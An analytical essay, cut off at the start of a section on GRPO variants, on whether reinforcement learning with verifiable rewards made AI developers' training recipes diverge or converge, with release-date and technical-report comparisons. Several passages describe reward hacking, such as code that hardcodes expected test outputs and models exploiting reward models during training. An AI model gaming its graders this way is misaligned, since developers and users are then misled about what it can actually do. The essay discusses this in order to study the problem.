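# Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards after 2024: did it end AI developers' convergence on RLHF or repeat it?

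## Training on checkable answers, and what convergence means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models by having a program check each answer a model writes and reward the correct ones. It works for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as sums with known results or code that has to pass tests. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers who named the method, credits its first successful uses to OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and to DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lambert recounts in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* that the whole AI industry made this kind of training a priority soon after those releases.

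Between 2020 and 2024, the main developers settled on one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from a model of what people prefer. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR) may have led developers to train their models in different ways, or they may have all moved to a new shared method, and faster than before. This matters to anyone who uses one company's model to check another's, because models trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes.

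### The RLHF recipe

Developers first train a base model, which only predicts the next piece of text. A base model has a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. Everything developers do afterwards to make the model useful and well behaved is called post-training, which includes both RLHF and RLVR.

The recipe that others followed comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, and hired 40 contractors to supply the human judgement.

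1. The contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors then ranked different outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. From these comparisons the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a person would prefer and to express that as a single score.
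3. On another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all, the fine-tuned model wrote answers and the reward model scored them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the first model so that its scores rose.

Step 3 usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced in step 1, because a model trained long enough against a fixed scorer learns to produce answers that score well but read badly. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that these preferences were mostly those of their own labellers and researchers.

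By 2024 most leading developers used some version of RLHF. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) calls the InstructGPT sequence the standard recipe of early post-training, and describes how preference training became part of making chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Meta put Llama 3.1 through several rounds of preference training with extensive human feedback. The versions varied a fair amount. Many open projects dropped the separate reward model and trained directly on the comparisons, a shortcut called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and developers increasingly used AI models to supply part of the preference data. The companies with the strongest models also published little about their data. Developers' convergence on the outline of RLHF is therefore well documented, but their convergence on the details is much less so.

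### How RLVR works

RLVR keeps the third step and changes where the score comes from. Lambert and colleagues take the RLHF objective and put a verifier in the reward model's place. The verifier is a function that receives a prompt and an answer and returns a fixed reward if the answer is correct (10 in their runs, usually 1 elsewhere) and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty for drifting stays. Training then goes round a loop:

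1. Take a problem and have the model write several answers to it, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Run the verifier on each answer.
3. Adjust the model so that the correct answers become more probable.
4. Repeat with other problems, and come back to the same ones later.

In the last step, RLVR can, by Lambert's account, make hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. Ordinary fine-tuning passes over its examples once or twice.

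Lambert gives a simple example of a mathematics check, in which the problem asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model reasons at any length and puts its final answer in a marked box. A program extracts the number with a one-line search rule and compares it with 77. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The reasoning before the box is not scored, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns as much as one with no errors.

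For code, the verifier is a set of unit tests, small checks that run a program on known inputs. If the task is to write a function `fib(n)` that returns the nth Fibonacci number, the verifier runs `fib(0)`, `fib(1)` and `fib(10)` and checks that they return 0, 1 and 55. In the most common set-up, an answer earns a reward only if it passes every test. Many different programs can pass, which is why the rewards are called "verifiable". The researchers first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but a checking function doesn't need a single true answer to compare with. The method's characteristic weakness is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a function that contained only those three values would also pass.

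Reward models are also vulnerable to reward hacking, arguably more so. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's researchers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks partly because models had exploited them during large training runs, and retraining the reward model each time took substantial resources. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the verifier's, the results were noisier than with the verifier alone.

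Verifiers are available only for some tasks, though, and none can decide whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear. Lambert notes that models trained with a great deal of RLVR still go through a great deal of RLHF (DeepSeek-R1's training returns to preference reward models near the end), and in a lecture, *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, he calls the clean distinction between the two "pedagogical". Real training runs mix the two kinds of reward. This complicates the question of whether RLVR ended the convergence on RLHF, because a developer can adopt RLVR without giving up RLHF.

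### Where the idea came from

Rewarding a system for correct answers is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and researchers had tried it on language models well before o1. In 2022, a system called CodeRL rewarded generated code that passed unit tests, as *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) recounts. That same year, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced a self-taught reasoner in *STaR*. A model writes out its reasoning for many questions, attempts that end in a wrong answer are discarded, and the original model is fine-tuned on the rest. The improved model then writes the reasoning for the next round. When the model could not solve a question, the researchers showed it the correct answer and had it write reasoning that led there. On a test of everyday common sense, a model with 6 billion parameters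 reached 72.5%, about level with a fine-tuned model 30 times its size. Although *STaR* is formally imitation, Zelikman and colleagues show that discarding the failures approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

In January 2024, *ReFT* (2024) described RLVR before it had that name. It used PPO with a reward of 1 when the extracted answer matched the known one and, on numerical problems, an optional 0.1 for at least producing a number. A month later, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek would use for R1. Its own GRPO runs took their scores from a learned reward model, so they were not quite RLVR, although that model was trained on labels from a rule that checks answers.

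*Tülu 3* introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) in November 2024, two months after o1. Lambert and colleagues ran RLVR with PPO as the last stage, after preference training. They used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can check. On their largest model, this stage took only 75 steps and raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9% to 67.3%.

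So the basic idea was public before o1 appeared. In Lambert's view, developers still lacked scale and base models good enough to benefit. Several sources suggest that this training only became workable with models from about 2024 onwards. The sudden common adoption therefore has two possible explanations, which the dates alone can't distinguish. Developers may have imitated a visible success, or their base models may have crossed the same threshold at about the same time, after which each developer had its own reasons to try the method.

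### What GRPO computes

PPO needs to know whether an answer did better than expected, and for this it trains a further model, about as large as the one in training, to predict the score. GRPO does away with that model and compares each answer with the others in its group. If the model writes G answers to one question and they earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

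Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Limiting how far each update can move the model keeps training stable.

If two of eight answers are correct, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, it would get about +2.65 and the wrong ones about −0.38, so correct answers are reinforced more strongly when they are rarer.

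If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean. Every advantage is then zero (implementations handle the division by zero), and the reward provides no training signal for that question. Lambert's lecture lists the usual remedies, which are to choose problems that the model solves between 20% and 80% of the time and to drop any group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

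A model learns from a problem only if it sometimes solves it. Two developers could therefore run identical code on the same list of problems, and their models would still learn from different parts of the list if the base models differed. In DeepSeek's first experiment, a base model trained with only GRPO and rule-based rewards, using 16 answers per question, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known American mathematics competition. If the base model had never solved such problems, the training would have had no correct answers to reinforce.

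### Three things that "convergence" can mean

"Convergence" covers three separate claims. Method convergence means that developers use the same training steps. Output convergence means that their models produce the same answers, right or wrong. Correlated failure means that different developers' models fail together more often than they would by chance.

The third does not necessarily follow from the first, but it is easy to assume that it does, partly because the best-known argument about such dangers starts from a case where the inference is harmless. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan consider a world in which every employer or lender uses the same algorithm. If that algorithm does badly in unusual conditions, everyone who relies on it does badly at once. Companies that all use RLVR share a procedure, but each has its own base model, problems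 and verifiers.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) tested whether partial sharing of this kind leads to shared failures. They expected systems built from common components to fail the same people more often. They divided the observed rate at which all systems fail the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. If two systems each fail 10% of people, independent failures would mean that both fail 1% of people; if both actually fail 5%, the ratio is 5. Sharing training data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a base model gave mixed results, which surprised the researchers, and much depended on how they adapted the model to its task. The systems were small classifiers, several years older than today's models, and the study did not test shared training procedures in the sense discussed here. Still, if sharing a base model does not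 guarantee shared failures, using the same training recipe on different base models is unlikely to guarantee them.

Differences in question difficulty alone can push the ratio above 1. Suppose half the questions in a test are so easy that nobody gets them wrong, and two unrelated models each err independently on 20% of the other half. Each model's overall error rate is 10%, so by chance both would be wrong on 1% of questions. They are actually both wrong on 2%, which makes the ratio 2 even though the models have nothing in common except that the same questions are hard for both.

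Agreement between models' outputs can be a misleading measure of convergence. RLVR rewards correct answers, so if it works, models will agree more simply because they are right more often. Two models that each score 95% must agree on at least 90% of the questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore considers only questions that both models get wrong, and measures how often they choose the same wrong option. With four options, random choice among the three wrong ones would produce a match one time in three. The paper acknowledges that this measure is also imperfect, since some wrong options are closer to the truth and any good model may be drawn to them.

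Models may give the same answers without common reinforcement learning, because their developers trained them on much the same web text or because one developer trained its model on another's outputs. Two models can also fail on the same questions while giving quite different wrong answers, so correlated failure doesn't require output convergence.

A shared training method could still plausibly produce shared failures. If every developer rewards the final answer but not the reasoning, every model can earn reward by habits such as typing in the expected test results. I think this is a reason to look for shared failures, particularly reward hacking, but it doesn't show that they exist.

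Correlation can also be less harmful than it sounds. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that when the number of jobs is fixed, a hiring algorithm shared by all firms leaves as many people without work as a mixture of algorithms would. A shared algorithm may also make a flaw easier to find, because the outcomes trace back to one source. That could hold for language models too, since a weakness found in one company's model would warn the other companies. The point about jobs applies less well, because the number of correct answers isn't fixed and every model can fail on the same question. A closer parallel is the case where each firm hires anyone above a set score, and there Hedden and Raghavan grant that a person would have a better chance of being hired under a mixture.

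With the three claims apart, it is possible to list what would count as evidence on each side.

| Claim | "RLVR broke the uniformity" | "RLVR repeated it" |
|---|---|---|
| Method convergence | Recipes differ more between developers than they did under RLHF: some do without RLVR, some drop preference training, or they combine the stages in different ways | Nearly every leading developer adds RLVR within months, gives it a similar place in the recipe and keeps RLHF beside it |
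| Output convergence | When two developers' models are both wrong, they choose the same wrong answer less often than earlier pairs of similar accuracy did | They choose the same wrong answer as often as before, or more often |
| Correlated failure | Different developers' models exploit different graders and break under different tests, after allowing for difficulty | The same weaknesses appear across developers, and appear less in comparable models without RLVR |

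Post-training recipes can change quickly and still be similar across developers, so novelty alone is not evidence for or against convergence. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert judged that recipes had changed more in the past year than in the previous three. The change was to train several specialist models and merge them into one, and he named models from Xiaomi, DeepSeek, Nvidia and OpenAI that all use this method.

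The rows may also have different answers, and the lower two are harder to settle than the first. Release dates and technical reports can show that developers adopted the same method, but not whether their models then made similar errors. Comparing finished models can reveal such errors, but it can't show that RLVR caused them, because the models have so much else in common. To isolate RLVR's effect, a researcher has to compare the same base model with and without the RLVR stage.

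## Release dates: how fast developers followed o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September 2024. Within 165 days, six other developers had released reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. After InstructGPT, more than a year passed before the first of OpenAI's main rivals put an RLHF model on sale. Developers therefore seem to have adopted RLVR faster than RLHF, though the comparison depends a good deal on the start dates chosen, and Meta was slower with RLVR.

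### What OpenAI told its rivals about o1

OpenAI gave rivals little more than an outline of how it had trained o1. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced the model, described large-scale reinforcement learning that taught o1 to use its chain of thought. The model learned to notice its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and drop an approach that wasn't working. Two plots showed accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rising steadily with the computing power used for training and with the time the model spent on each answer. Both plots used a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy required several times as much computing power as the last.

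o1's results gave rivals a strong reason to try the method. On the 2024 AIME, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

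OpenAI disclosed almost nothing a rival would need to copy o1's training: it left out the source of the reward, the training problems, the amount of data and the size of the model. It also didn't say that a program checked the answers. Lambert and others who call o1 the first big success of RLVR are therefore making an inference, though a reasonable one.

OpenAI also hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a summary written by a model. It wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation, which would only work if it didn't train the reasoning to look acceptable. It did not want to show users this untrained reasoning. It also cited the user experience and "competitive advantage".

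### Nine followers

The table lists the first reasoning model from each of nine developers and some later, fuller releases. Most of the dates are from the model records of Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. The dates for R1-Lite, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Kimi k1.5 are the companies' announcement dates.

| Developer | Model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
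| DeepSeek | R1-Lite preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| OpenAI | o1, full version | 17 December 2024 | 96 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
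| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 194 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 | 28 April 2025 | 228 |
| Mistral | Magistral | 10 June 2025 | 271 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M1 | 13 June 2025 | 274 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 573 |

The median lag for the nine developers is 158 days. Two Chinese companies had previews out before OpenAI released the full o1.

Some of these lags depend on what counts as a release. A preview can be rough, and if only finished models count, DeepSeek's lag grows from 69 days to 130, and Alibaba's from 77 to 174 (it released the final QwQ-32B in March 2025). According to Epoch AI, xAI published Grok 3 on 17 February but released the version that outside programmers could build on on 9 April. Using the later date would make xAI's lag 209 days. By either measure, most leading developers had a reasoning model out by the spring of 2025.

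Meta is the clear exception. Its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, answered without a long chain of thought. Its first flagship reasoning model, Muse Spark, came a year later.

### The same count for RLHF

Epoch AI dates InstructGPT to 27 January 2022. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way and released it ten months later. It was the first such product to reach a mass audience.

| Model | Release | Days after InstructGPT | Days after ChatGPT |
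|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 27 January 2022 | 0 | – |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 30 November 2022 | 307 | 0 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 14 March 2023 | 411 | 104 |
| Llama 2-Chat (Meta) | 18 July 2023 | 537 | 230 |
| Baichuan 2-Chat (Baichuan) | 6 September 2023 | 587 | 280 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Google) | 13 December 2023 | 685 | 378 |

The next table gives lags in days, from several starting points, for Anthropic, Google and Meta, which were all around for both RLHF and RLVR. Comparing the same companies is fairer than counting followers, which would exaggerate RLVR's spread relative to RLHF's because more companies existed by 2024. DeepSeek, Moonshot, xAI and Mistral all date from 2023, so none of them could have responded to InstructGPT.

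| Clock starts at | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF: InstructGPT, the first product | 411 | 685 | 537 |
| RLHF: the InstructGPT paper, 4 March 2022 | 375 | 649 | 501 |
| RLHF: ChatGPT, the first mass product | 104 | 378 | 230 |
| RLVR: o1-preview, the first product | 165 | 98 | 573 |
| RLVR: DeepSeek-R1 and its published recipe | 35 | 32 days before it | 443 |

If we measure from the first product to use each method, Anthropic and Google adopted RLVR far faster than RLHF, and Meta was about a month slower. If we measure RLHF adoption from ChatGPT instead, only Google was faster with RLVR. Anthropic took 61 days longer to follow o1 than to follow ChatGPT, and Meta took almost a year longer.

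The RLHF comparison could start from either InstructGPT or ChatGPT. InstructGPT showed that RLHF worked, but it was a service for programmers, and ChatGPT showed how many people wanted the result. o1 arrived when a mass market for chatbots already existed, so it could demonstrate the method and attract customers at the same time. Commercially, ChatGPT is therefore the closer match. But rivals had been able to read the InstructGPT paper for nearly nine months when ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic's researchers had published their own paper on training an assistant with RLHF in April 2022, so the 104 days between ChatGPT and Claude mostly reflect when Anthropic chose to release a product.

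Google's figure for RLHF is also uncertain. Its chatbot Bard opened to the public on 21 March 2023, 111 days after ChatGPT. But Bard first ran on LaMDA, an older model, and the training Google had published for LaMDA used human ratings but not reinforcement learning.

The order of events also differed between the two methods. With RLHF, OpenAI published the recipe within weeks of the product. With RLVR, the product came first, and the first full recipe for a model about as strong as o1 came 130 days later, in DeepSeek's R1 paper. (*Tülu 3* was earlier, but RLVR played only a small part in it.) DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google had all released reasoning models before the R1 paper came out. xAI and Anthropic released theirs 28 and 35 days after it, which is very little time to build and test a model around a new recipe, so both projects were probably well under way by then. Only developers that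 released models later, such as Mistral, could have started from the R1 paper.

Both adoptions look slow when measured from the first research paper. OpenAI researchers fine-tuned a language model on human preferences in September 2019, three and a half years before Claude's release. RLVR's adoption was faster, but how much faster depends heavily on the paper chosen. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came about two and a half years after *CodeRL* (2022) and 13 months after *ReFT* (January 2024).

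### How far behind the followers were

A developer can adopt a leader's method quickly and still have much weaker models. Epoch AI measures this lag in capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Epoch AI uses the index to calculate how long each model held first place. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The longest leads since then are 98 days for o1 and 96 for the smaller o1-mini. The median for the 17 leaders from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026 is about seven weeks.

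These leads are for individual models, not companies. OpenAI kept first place when o1 overtook o1-mini, and it led for 194 days in total, until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is almost three times the 69 days it took a rival to release any reasoning model.

Leads had also become short before reasoning models appeared. In the first half of 2024, three models from the RLHF period, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, each held first place for less than six weeks. Developers therefore probably followed o1 quickly in part because the race was already close, rather than because of anything special about RLVR. The lead times are somewhat unreliable, because Epoch AI counts any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader. Epoch AI also moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026, after producing all the figures given here.

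The first two companies to follow o1 were Chinese, but Chinese models stayed behind American ones. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 they trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. DeepSeek-R1 was near the low end of that range, outscoring o1-preview 130 days after that model's release. No Chinese model passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did in January 2026. In Epoch AI's newest scores, which run to August 2026, the strongest Chinese model is Moonshot's Kimi K3. On its release in July, it outscored every American model released before March, which put it roughly five months behind.

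Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail closed ones by a similar gap, largely because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. A stricter test, in which the best estimate for the open model has to be higher than that for the closed model it is catching, gives six months. Even that may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

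### Faster progress after o1

Developers had a good reason to adopt the method, whatever their rivals were doing. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index rose by about 6 points a year among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and by about 14 points a year among reasoning models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview, the trend line for reasoning models was already at 137.3, compared with about 132.6 for other models, a gap equal to roughly nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

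DeepSeek's models show how large the gain could be for one company. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on the same base model and released 25 days later, scored 139.7. The 6.6-point gain is about a year's progress at the older rate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the strongest of the non-reasoning models, five weeks after R1. It scored 137.6, lower than R1, though the margins of error overlap.

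The speed-up may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Other accelerating curves also fitted well. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. But the three measures that did speed up rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where RLVR has the most tasks to train on.

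It is also hard to credit RLVR alone. Epoch AI points out that developers started using more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more computing power per answer around the same time.

The timing of the acceleration is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI placed it in April 2024 on Epoch's own index, five months before o1-preview. The analysis also found a smaller acceleration in October 2024 on a measure from the evaluation group METR, which estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, puts the break in METR's measure in February or March 2024 instead, and notes that several models without a built-in chain of thought are on the faster trend. The two estimates for METR's measure differ by more than half a year, so they are weak evidence about what caused the change. If the early dates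 are right, though, something other than o1-style training was already speeding up progress.

### Imitation, parallel work and shared labels

Release dates don't show when developers started work. A developer that started in early 2024 and one that started right after o1 could release models on the same day, and both would look like imitators. Some of the followers must have had a head start. Alibaba released its QwQ preview 11 weeks after o1-preview, which is a short time to collect problems, build verifiers, stabilize the training and test the result. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1. For these companies, OpenAI's announcement may have mattered mainly as evidence that the idea was worth scaling up.

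DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 came out on the same day, so neither team could have worked from the other's paper. Both teams may have been responding to o1, or their base models may have become good enough for reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards at about the same time.

Meta's delay suggests that releasing a reasoning model took a decision to pursue the method as well as a good enough base model. Epoch AI gives about the same score, 129, to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from that September. Alibaba released a reasoning model within ten weeks of Qwen2.5-72B, while Meta didn't release one until 2026. This is only one pair of companies, and the scores are for finished models, not base models.

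The table of release dates also groups models by how they behave, since "reasoning model" does not name a single training method. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) presented the model as the first "hybrid" reasoning model, which can answer at once or think at length, up to a limit that programmers can set. Users could read its thinking, whereas OpenAI had hidden o1's. Anthropic said it had optimised somewhat less for mathematics and programming competitions and more for the work that businesses do, but it did not say how it had trained the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet belongs among the followers because of what it does, and its release date does not show whether Anthropic's problems, rewards or training stages resembled OpenAI's.

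Lists of reasoning models can also date adoption too early or miss it entirely. For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after 27 February 2025 as a reasoning model. This does not distort its trend line, which uses only models that set a new record, but the same rule would date Meta's first reasoning model to April 2025, a year too early. *Tülu 3* was trained with RLVR but appears on no list of reasoning models because it is an ordinary chat model. Other developers may also have trained chat models with RLVR before o1, and release dates would not reveal it.

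## Technical reports: what the recipes share and where human preferences remain

Outsiders depend on technical reports to learn how a developer trained a reasoning model, and these come mostly from companies that also release their models' weights. The reports describe much the same loop of sampling, grading and reinforcing answers. They also show that most developers kept training models to satisfy human preferences, although a language model now does much of the judging that contractors did for InstructGPT.

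### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1-Zero was close to pure RLVR, with no SFT and no preference data. Its reward came from two rules, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers. It became good at mathematics, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages.

For R1 itself, DeepSeek went back to the base model and alternated imitation with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its authors have since extended to cover R1, sets out four stages:

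1. Cold-start SFT: the base model imitated a small set of long, readable solutions.
2. Reasoning RL: GRPO trained the model on problems with checkable answers, and only rules supplied the reward.
3. Rejection sampling and more SFT: the model wrote many candidate answers and DeepSeek kept the best. It mixed these with examples of other tasks, about 800,000 in all, and trained by imitation again.
4. Final RL: rules still scored the reasoning problems, while reward models scored open-ended answers.

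DeepSeek tested the model after every stage, so the scores roughly show what each stage contributed. In the table, AIME is the mathematics competition, and IF-Eval measures how often a model follows explicit instructions. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's.

| Model after | Source of the reward | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
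|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (RLVR only) | Rules for accuracy and format | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 | 53.6 |
| Cold-start SFT | None | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| Reasoning RL | Rules for accuracy, format and language | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Rejection sampling and SFT | None, though DeepSeek selected the examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| Final RL (the released R1) | Rules, plus reward models for preferences | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

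Reasoning RL raised the AIME score by 15 points but did little to improve scores on the preference tests, and Arena-Hard fell by almost 4 points. The final stage added less than 2 points on AIME, but about 25 on AlpacaEval and 17 on Arena-Hard. A developer that stopped after reasoning RL would have had a strong mathematics model that people liked much less as an assistant.

There are two reasons for caution about those last gains. First, the final stage mixed both kinds of reward, so the table doesn't show their separate effects, and the model's rating on competitive programming problems also rose, from 1746 to 2029. Second, language models judge the answers on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, and DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on pairs of answers judged by another language model, DeepSeek-V3. Training a model to satisfy one AI judge may well raise its score with another, whatever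 people think of the answers.

DeepSeek also limited its use of preference rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that for tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing, the researchers had human annotators create example answers and ran RL for only a few hundred steps. Longer training would have given the model more chances to exploit the reward model.

The survey infers that preference rewards became workable only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust. That may be right for a run of R1's size, but it isn't a general rule, because *Tülu 3* put preference training first and RLVR last, and its mathematics scores still improved.

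### Six recipes compared

Five reports published at the same time as R1 or later cover enough of the same ground to compare with it. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes Moonshot's reasoning model of that name. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) covers Alibaba's Qwen3, and *Magistral* (2025) covers Mistral's first reasoning models. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) comes from the Chinese company MiniMax, and *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) from the phone maker Xiaomi. In the table, "KL penalty" means the penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model.

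| Report | RL algorithm | Rewards | KL penalty | Choice of problems | Order of stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1* | GRPO | Rules, then rules plus reward models | Yes | Hard problems with checkable answers | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT, mixed RL |
| Du and colleagues | A form of mirror descent | Test cases for code, a reward model for mathematics | Yes, as part of the algorithm | By the model's own pass rate | SFT, SFT on long reasoning, RL |
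| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | GRPO | Rules, then rules plus two kinds of model grading | Not stated | As hard as possible but still learnable | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT, general RL |
| *Magistral* | GRPO with changes | Rules for correctness, format, length and language | No | Two rounds of filtering by pass rate | RL directly on a finished chat model |
| *MiniMax-M1* | CISPO | Rules or a reward model, depending on the task | No | Drops groups that are all right or all wrong | SFT, then RL |
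| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Separate RL for each specialist | Programs, plus model grading against rubrics | Not stated | By pass rate for some tasks | SFT, specialist RL, merging |

All six developers scored final answers, built their reasoning training around checkable problems and tried to avoid problems that were too easy or too hard. Moonshot's algorithm has a different name and derivation from DeepSeek's GRPO, but both compare each answer's score with the average for the same problem instead of using a separate model to predict scores. Neither team had the other's report to copy from.

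The order of stages varies more. DeepSeek and Alibaba used almost the same four-part sequence. Mistral started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a finished chat model, and trained it with RL alone, which raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.8% to 73.6%. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, added a step before SFT that trained the base model on a large amount of reasoning data, partly to give the later RL more reasoning ability to build on (*Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking*, 2025).

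Developers also disagreed about whether small models benefit from RL. DeepSeek had found that small models did better by imitating a large reasoning model than by doing their own RL. Mistral tested this on a 24-billion-parameter model, which scored 65.4% on AIME 2024 after imitation alone, 65.8% after RL alone, and 70.7% after imitation followed by RL. Alibaba relied on imitation for its smaller models. Only the two flagship Qwen3 models went through all four stages, while the six smaller ones learned from the flagships' outputs and token probabilities, which took about a tenth of the computation. Most of the downloadable Qwen3 models have therefore had no RLVR of their own, even though the family counts as an RLVR adopter.

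The recipes differ most in the problems used for training. Alibaba used only 3,995 problems for Qwen3's reasoning RL, and 170 training steps on them raised the largest model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Mistral used about 38,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems. Xiaomi listed about 320,000 tasks for training MiMo-V2-Flash as an agent, including 150,000 for web search and 120,000 for coding. These totals cover different kinds of training, so comparing their sizes means little, but the developers clearly didn't use the same set of problems.

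Difficulty filters make the lists diverge further because developers apply them with their own models. Mistral began with 699,000 mathematics problems and removed those whose answers a program couldn't check, which left 501,000. An older Mistral model then tried each problem 16 times, and Mistral dropped the problems that the model never solved or solved too often. Mistral trained a small model on the remaining problems. This model was stronger than the older one, and Mistral used it to grade the whole original set again because the older model would have rejected many hard but valid problems as unsolvable.

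Mistral's last filter removed problems where most of the model's attempts agreed with each other but disagreed with the answer key, on the reasonable assumption that the key was probably wrong. If the key was right in some of these cases, the filter removed problems on which the model made a consistent mistake, so training couldn't correct it. If several developers use this filter, errors that their models already share before RL would tend to remain afterward. None of the reports tests whether that happens.

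### DAPO, Dr. GRPO and CISPO

Researchers have published many variants of GRPO since R1. Most keep the basic method and change how far a single update can move the model or how much weight each answer gets.

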